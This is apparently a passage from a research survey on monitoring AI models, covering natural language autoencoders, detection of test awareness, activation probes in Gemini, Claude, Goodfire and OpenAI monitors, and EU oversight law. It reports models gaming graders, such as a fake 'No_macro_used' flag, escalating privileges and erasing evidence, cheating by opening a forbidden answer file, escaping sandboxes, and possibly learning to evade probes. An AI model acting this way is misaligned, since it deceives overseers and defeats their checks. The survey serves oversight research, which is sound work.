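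A draft paper by Denamganaï (2026), *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap. He used the reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The right description matched better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a copy with one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points), which could easily be chance. A human reader would have a harder task, since the test compared the reconstructor's output directly with the original activation, and a reader can't do that.

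The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto saw this in all five standard runs with small models and synthetic data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of it in Claude, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

The descriptions of Claude's internal states often contain false claims about the text, and these did not become rarer during training. Claims about themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

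Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by having a judge model reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can also check claims only against the text or its likely continuations, so it neither rewards true claims about the model's inner state nor penalizes false ones, even though such claims are the main reason to use an NLA.

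### Signs that a model suspects a test

In a blackmail test much like the one in the Jacobian lens research, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer who planned to shut it down, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased some misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test.

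To estimate how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript. Another model graded each description, and they flagged a transcript if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives some of the rates:

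| Source of transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real Claude.ai conversations, from users who opted in to training | Under 1% |

The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

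Absolute rates are hard to interpret because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the method would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The team recommends using the rates only to compare settings.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it. They first steered the model with a direction computed from prompts telling it that it was being tested. On all six evaluations, the share of flagged transcripts rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering also changes the activation that the verbalizer reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can detect the concept, much as adding a probe's weights to an activation raises that probe's score.

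The second experiment avoids this problem. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory. The share of flagged transcripts was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state separates tests from real use, but they point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way to these changes. Their point applies especially to SWE-bench, where the grader counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as signs of awareness. A model can recognize a well-known benchmark without suspecting that anyone is currently testing it.

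The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens seldom includes the relevant sentence in a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of the tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it, so a transcript with no flags is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

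### Use in audits of later models

Anthropic used NLAs again before it released Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLAs described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model's text never mentioned. In another case, which Bazzani and Mossing recount, an early version of the model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLAs described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

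According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs also revealed cases during Opus 4.8's training in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. Anthropic reports in the Claude Mythos 5 system card that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading were again significant, and that the model did not always put them into words.

No one knows the right answer in these cases, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model that recommended chocolate for soup, whose hidden motive they knew. An automated auditor had to discover that the model's odd habits all came from exploiting supposed biases in its graders. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also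 mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but not the general idea of pleasing the grader.

### The privileged-information test

A fluent description of an activation may add nothing to what an observer could learn from the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tests whether Patchscopes and LatentQA provide privileged information, which it defines as information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model.

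They first used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the second model the original text and the question but no activation. With Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline got 64 per cent right on average, the same as LatentQA and far more than Patchscopes (38 per cent). With Ministral-8B, it beat both. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

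The next experiment showed how a describer could answer without privileged information. The team trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations. When this model had the activations from every token, answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as LatentQA's in most categories. A describer might implicitly do the same, recovering the text and then answering from its own general knowledge.

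To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and other attributes. They trained the target on biographies of these people but kept the biographies from the describer. In the first version, the attributes fitted the associations of each name. The second shuffled them, and the third used made-up names and attributes. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

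| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods did worse when the name no longer indicated the answer. With the shuffled biographies, the describer's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the attributes the target had learned.

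Another possible explanation for the zeros is that the activations held little of this information. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe got only 18 to 38 per cent right. The team got a clearer result by reversing the roles, teaching the made-up facts to the describer and taking activations from a target that had never seen them. A faithful describer should have scored zero, but LatentQA gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent, using information that can only have come from the describer.

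### Whether NLAs answer the objection

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. Unlike the older methods, an NLA has a reconstructor that sees only the description, so a high score shows that the description carries information about that particular activation. But the activation also contains much of the input, so the description may still be mostly a summary of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track an NLA's progress.

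The researchers' best evidence that the descriptions reflect more than the visible text comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions named the right language and almost never another. The verbalizer received only the activations, so they must have contained some information about the language. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

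Editing the descriptions also affects the model's behaviour. In the couplet, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description (along with related words), ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. But as Šekrst and Geld note, the edit may work like an extra instruction, in which case its effect would not show that the original description was an accurate account of the model's beliefs.

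The second half of the objection, that the verbalizer may draw on its own knowledge, is harder to answer. In the chocolate experiment, the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained information about the grader biases, and it could have mentioned them without reading them from the activation. Such a description would still help an auditor who wants to know what the model learned in training, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what influenced one answer. A useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary version of the model and see whether it still mentions the biases.

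Bazzani and Mossing come closest to a direct test. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen did better when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The verbalizer had also been trained to describe texts, and a fairer comparison would give Qwen similar training with access to the text.

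Bazzani and Mossing's results are less encouraging for explaining why a model gave an answer. Neither longer training nor a better design made NLAs better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a mistake. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

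### The cost of a description

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing the activation at every token of a 500-token reply would take about 250,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The NLA also has to be trained. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A provider may not have to repeat the training after every small update. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, and that performance dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried.

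Sampling makes the method practical but easily misses brief signals. If 1 per cent of a response's tokens carry a sign of suspicion, 50 random tokens have about a 39 per cent chance of including one. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window so that one description covers many tokens. When a model was inventing a record, signs of this appeared throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage. But a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply became harder to recover as the window grew.

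For live use, it makes most sense to run an NLA after a monitor that uses less compute has raised an alert. At 100 tokens per second, a description would take about five seconds, and software could describe several activations in parallel while a suspicious command is on hold. The reviewer would still have to treat the descriptions as leads that need confirming. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. Researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which would take too long to produce while a command is on hold.

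## Activation probes that screen live traffic

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of an activation's values, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation. Probes therefore take little enough compute that a company can run them on every conversation. Companies use them mainly to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and increasingly to detect misconduct by the model itself.

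The usual alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read the conversation, which can double the cost of serving. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that one such moderator, with 8 billion parameters, added about 480 milliseconds to each response. The moderator also had to read the full response before deciding, by which time the user had seen it.

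A probe avoids most of this cost because the model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, estimate this work for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition for each number:

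2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the activation probe needs.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe scores each token, but the software has to reach a verdict on a whole prompt or reply. Suppose suspicious tokens get positive scores and harmless ones get −1. One message of eight tokens contains a single score of 6, perhaps because a harmless word happened to resemble the training examples. Another contains three suspicious tokens in a row, with scores of 3, 4 and 3. The last column adds 992 harmless tokens to the second message:

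| Way of combining the scores | One isolated high score | Three high scores in a row | The same three among 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.13 | 0.63 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of three neighbours | 1.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The mean ranks the two short messages correctly, but extra text dilutes it. The maximum is not diluted, but it ranks the harmless message above the suspicious one. The rolling mean, which takes the highest average over any short window, avoids both problems in this example.

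An attention probe learns which tokens deserve the most weight:

f = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small network transforms it. The learned vector v gives the token's score, and the learned vector q determines its weight. Real probes use several pairs of v and q and add up the results.

This weighting works well on short prompts but not on very long ones. If 100 suspicious tokens each get a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and all other tokens get a weight of 1, the suspicious tokens carry 94 per cent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1.6 per cent in a prompt of 900,000.

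### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The researchers found that harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate security work. For example, a question about how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 could easily come from a student.

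The team trained its probes on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the memory of the AI chips. The team therefore looked for designs that would carry over from short prompts to long ones. These are some of the error rates, with three Gemini models that judged the same prompts as text:

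| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn chats | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.1% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, rolling mean | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
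| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The first two probes missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts. A probe that applied the attention weights within windows of ten tokens, then took the highest window score, missed 3 per cent. One probe that instead took the maximum over single tokens missed none of these attacks but flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

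The weighted error in the last column also covers tests that the table leaves out. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many users. A false alarm on a harmless security question counts for less than a missed attack. A company with other priorities might rank the classifiers differently.

One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, a variant of the rolling-mean design, had a weighted error of 2.50 per cent. Flash and Pro both had lower errors, so the results don't support the researchers' claim that this probe outperformed all the language models. Their more cautious claim, that the best probes perform comparably to these models, is reasonable given the wide margins of error. The probes also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

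The probe's design affected its error much more than the random starting point of its training did. The team trained each design 100 times from different starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the simplest design to the best one lowered it by 3.9 points. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 designs. The two designs the team selected from this search both used something like taking a maximum.

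### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade combines a classifier that uses little compute with one that uses more. In the DeepMind version, the software sets two thresholds for the probe's score. It accepts prompts below the lower threshold and flags prompts above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to a larger model, which classifies them from their text.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8 per cent of prompts, and it was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. Passing on more prompts raised the error, presumably because the probe is more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is very high or very low. Kramár and colleagues also found a setting that slightly exceeded Flash's accuracy at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error for most of these settings overlap, so the saving is better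 established than the gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, though, and may not match those on live traffic. The study also covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how well probes would detect a harmful reply. People who try to evade probes can sometimes succeed, as they can with text monitors.

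### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system screens both the prompt and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its predecessor, which used one text classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. That earlier system increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic. The new version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers while Claude writes, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

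Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin with a harmless question that the probe should not learn to flag. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position in training by the exponential of its averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. The probe then needs a high score only where the harm appears in a harmful conversation. Training also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, because the highest score gets the most weight there too. Training for hallucination probes addresses a similar problem by using the highest score within a name or date.

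In live use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average:

average now = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous average

With α at 0.5 and a starting average of 0, scores of 3, 4 and 3 give averages of 1.5, 2.75 and 2.875. The software stores only one number per conversation, and a single high score has a limited effect on the average.

If the running score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The DeepMind cascade hands the decision to the larger model, but Anthropic's system combines both scores:

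final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and classifier scores are both raw values before the sigmoid, with positive values indicating a likely attack. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score. Combining them helps because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's scores was lower than the correlation between the scores of two text classifiers.

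Anthropic tested the system on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a "shadow" deployment, which means that the system scored conversations without acting on the result. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the text classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempted attacks | Live traffic refused |
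|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single text classifier, which is an impressive reduction. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper contrasts the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the original system's 0.38 per cent, but its own comparison puts the previous generation at 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

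The last design also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single text classifier. These counts are too small to show that adding the probe made the system safer, but they suggest that Anthropic could drastically cut computation without making the system much weaker.

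*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that the Anthropic and DeepMind systems both target misuse by people, so neither addresses a model that learns during training to avoid a probe.

### Rare events and false alarms

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting models, is applying probes to misconduct by agents. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating on a task) and that probes detect it in real time. This result is only a correlation, so "know" is a strong word to use in the title.

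In October 2026 Goodfire's monitoring reached Baseten, a company that hosts models for other businesses. One published account of its accuracy gives a recall of 94 per cent with 8.7 per cent false positives, and another gives 93 per cent with 5.5 per cent. Both could be right if they refer to different thresholds.

If 100 out of 100,000 sessions are harmful, as in the first section's example, even the lower false-positive rate would produce far too many alarms for people to review. The number of flagged sessions would be:

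0.93 × 100 + 0.055 × 99,900 ≈ 93 + 5,495 ≈ 5,590

Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged sessions are harmful. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 186 hours. With the other pair of figures, the monitor would flag about 8,790 sessions, of which barely 1 per cent would be harmful.

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a larger model reads the 5,590 flagged sessions, which make up less than 6 per cent of the traffic. It confirms 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves about 84 harmful sessions and 55 harmless ones, so 60 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, and a person could review them all in under five hours.

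That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the larger model may be unusually likely to flag the same harmless sessions that the probe wrongly flagged. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of these sessions, it would pass on about 549 of them, and only 13 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A company therefore needs to measure the second stage's error rate on sessions that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

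False-positive rates per message and per session are also not directly comparable. If a session has 20 messages and the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per message means that about 18 per cent of harmless sessions will contain at least one false alarm, which is worse than a rate of 5.5 per cent per session.

The problem is much less severe when the target is common. Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, detects personal data in messages with probes that read sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes to a podcast with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, presents this as an example of interpretability in production. One challenge was to make probes trained on synthetic messages work on real ones. If 5,000 out of 100,000 messages contained personal data, and a probe had 93 per cent recall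 and a 5.5 per cent false-positive rate, about 47 per cent of the messages it flagged would contain personal data. False positives would also do less harm, because masking a harmless word is a smaller nuisance than refusing a request or suspending an account.

### OpenAI's random sample

A second stage cannot catch the seven harmful sessions that the probe missed, because it never receives them. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in the cascade that monitors its own agents by setting the thresholds of the initial activation probes low, so that they catch as much as possible. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* covers the cascade, which the company described in more detail on October 29, 2026. A language model reviews what the probes flag before the investigating agents do, and for sensitive work a further automated check compares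 the transcript with network records.

OpenAI also sends the language-model reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. In the example above, the reviewer would read about 4,720 extra sessions in each batch of 100,000 and find a missed harmful session in roughly every third batch. This is a poor way to catch individual cases, but over time it gives an estimate of how many the probes miss. It may also reveal kinds of misconduct missing from the training examples. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect these.

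OpenAI sends its most sensitive activity straight to the language-model reviewer, bypassing the probes. This means all internal use of its coding agent Codex and all reinforcement learning runs of its frontier models. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, perhaps because they would flag so much of this activity that screening it would save little work.

OpenAI has also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors. It reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a training run had reached the internet, and a person began to review it three minutes later. These results support the cascade as a whole, though nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the replay. They provide little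 evidence about the probes, which the September run may have bypassed.

OpenAI has more reason to develop activation probes because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's. The company then named activation monitoring as one alternative it was investigating, according to a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November 18 the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools.

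### Getting activations off the GPU

A probe adds little overhead only if the serving software can supply the activations without slowing down. This software is fast partly because it replays a fixed sequence of operations on the GPU, the chip that runs the model, and reuses memory as soon as it can. Stopping at every layer to copy an activation to the main computer disrupts both.

The volume of data is large. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and each number takes up 2 bytes:

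32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB per token

A 500-token reply produces 125 MiB of activations, and a server that handles 10,000 tokens per second produces about 2.6 gigabytes per second. If the probe runs on the GPU, only its score has to leave the GPU, which takes about 4 bytes per token. Exporting full activations makes more sense when a company wants to store them, train new probes on them or run several kinds of analysis.

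*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool for collecting activations from a model while it runs. A developer inserts a small operation at each point of interest in the model. When the computation reaches that point, the operation copies the activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model continues immediately. This area is a ring buffer, in which new data overwrite old data that the main computer has already collected. A separate program on the main computer checks for finished copies and transfers them in batches while the GPU works on the next step. It then labels each activation with its request and token and can save it in a database.

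Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It slowed the models by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent when they processed a fixed batch of requests. Collecting the same data with the standard method in PyTorch, the software library that most of these models use, slowed them by 34 to 60 per cent. When requests arrived at random, as they do in a live service, DMI-Lib slowed the models by about 6 per cent on average under moderate load. For example, the time per token for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

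These figures hold only while the connection between the GPU and the main computer can transfer data as fast as it is collected. In a stress test, the team collected data at 325 points while the model only read prompts, which produces activations faster than generating text does. Processing then took roughly seven to eight times as long. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

DMI-Lib can handle such an overload either by slowing the model down until all the data are exported or by not recording some requests. In one test, skipping requests cut the slowdown from 692 to 56 per cent. Skipping is acceptable for research, but a safety monitor that does it when traffic is heavy leaves some users unmonitored. An operator who needs full coverage would do better to record activations at fewer points in the model, which is often possible because a probe may need only one layer.

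Recording activations can also change the model's output. Copying two of the intermediate results inside attention caused small numerical differences in the usual number format, because it forced the GPU to round values it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. Probes on the residual stream avoid this problem, since copying the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit.

DMI-Lib transfers data in the background, so a reading may arrive after the model has emitted the token. A probe that has to block a reply is therefore better placed on the GPU. Either approach can work on very large models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified a serving program to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The same changes let the company steer the model while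 it was reasoning.

### Where text monitors do better

Cost aside, neither probes nor text classifiers are better on every measure. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary chats. The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the one built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either text classifier, enough that biologists and chemists would have noticed.

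The DeepMind results are similarly mixed. The rolling-mean probe missed half as many attacks in long prompts as Gemini 2.5 Flash and raised half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. Flash was better at detecting attacks that developed over several turns, missing 13.5 per cent compared with 26.3 per cent for the probe. It also missed about 21 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 42 per cent for the probe. To detect either kind of attack, a monitor probably has to work out what the user is trying to get, and a larger model with general knowledge is better at this.

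These comparisons somewhat favour the probes, which learned from labelled examples of the task, whereas Flash had only written instructions. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, nine tests of how well different methods interpret a model's written reasoning, has the same imbalance. Probes and classifiers based on word frequencies beat language-model monitors on six of the nine tests. The word-frequency classifiers had no access to activations, so their success suggests that some of this advantage came from labelled data. Garg's check of TalkTuner gave similar evidence.

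The instructions are also the text monitor's main practical advantage. If a company wants its monitor to cover a new kind of fraud, it can add a sentence to the instructions the same day, while a probe needs new training examples. A text monitor can also identify the passage it flagged, so a reviewer can check it.

Some methods combine prompting with probing. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes "prompted probing", which adds a description of the monitoring target to the model's input and then applies a probe to the resulting activations. TalkTuner did something similar by adding an unfinished sentence about the user. Processing the added text takes more computation, so prompted probing loses part of a plain probe's efficiency advantage.

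In the misuse tests, both kinds of monitor had access to text containing the evidence, so the results don't show whether probes can detect something a model never writes down. That ability would matter most for an agent whose written reasoning no longer mentions that it is cheating.

### Training a model on its own probe

A probe that detects cheating could also help prevent it. During reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the probe's score is high, so a correct answer receives less reward if the model cheated to get it.

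Goodfire published a method of this kind on November 5, 2026. Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes one of the experiments. Researchers gave models math puzzles and a file containing the answers, which they told the models not to open. With ordinary rewards, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire reports that using signals from inside the models sharply reduces this kind of cheating. It has tested the method only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects the method to work better on larger models because he thinks they will represent such concepts more cleanly.

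The main objection is that this training may ruin the probe as a monitor. Training changes a model's weights in whatever way increases reward. The model could get more reward by leaving the file closed, or by opening it with activations that no longer produce a high probe score. The second outcome would resemble what happened when OpenAI penalized "bad thoughts" in written reasoning.

A probe can lose its value even if the model never learns to disguise its cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 950 out of 1,000 runs and the probe flags 900 of them, a recall of about 95 per cent. If training eliminates those 900 cases, only the 50 that the probe misses remain, and its recall falls to zero. The model now cheats far less often, but a developer who relied on the probe alone would conclude that the cheating had stopped, and would need another monitor to find the rest.

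Goodfire was more cautious in March. According to notes by Rosa Del Mar (2026) on remarks by the company's Tom McGrath, Goodfire said it would avoid training on internal signals to reduce deception for now and would concentrate on measurable problems such as hallucinations. It also wanted to avoid interfering with plans to use interpretability as a "test set", a check never used in training. McGrath acknowledged that many researchers consider this line of work hard and possibly doomed.

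Cheating in the answer-file experiment is closer to deception than hallucination is, but a log can still record whether the model opened the file. A developer can therefore compare the probe's recall before and after training, using only runs in which the log shows cheating. Real deception often leaves no such log, which makes it a much riskier target for this kind of training.

Developers could also keep a second probe out of training and use it only for monitoring. It would need different examples from the first, and perhaps a different layer, because two similar probes would probably miss the same cases. Developers could instead keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, have it read the new model's text, and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that hallucination probes lost little accuracy when they read another model's text in this way.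 Training could change the copy's activations only by changing what the new model writes. But the probe would miss cheating that leaves no trace in the text.

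## The EU's human oversight duty and what an overseer can see

Companies voluntarily installed the monitors described so far, and they decide who receives the alerts. In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

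Some of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### The systems that Article 14 covers

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

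The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reports. Article 14 applies to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

An employer can't escape the duties by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this is because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May and may still change it.

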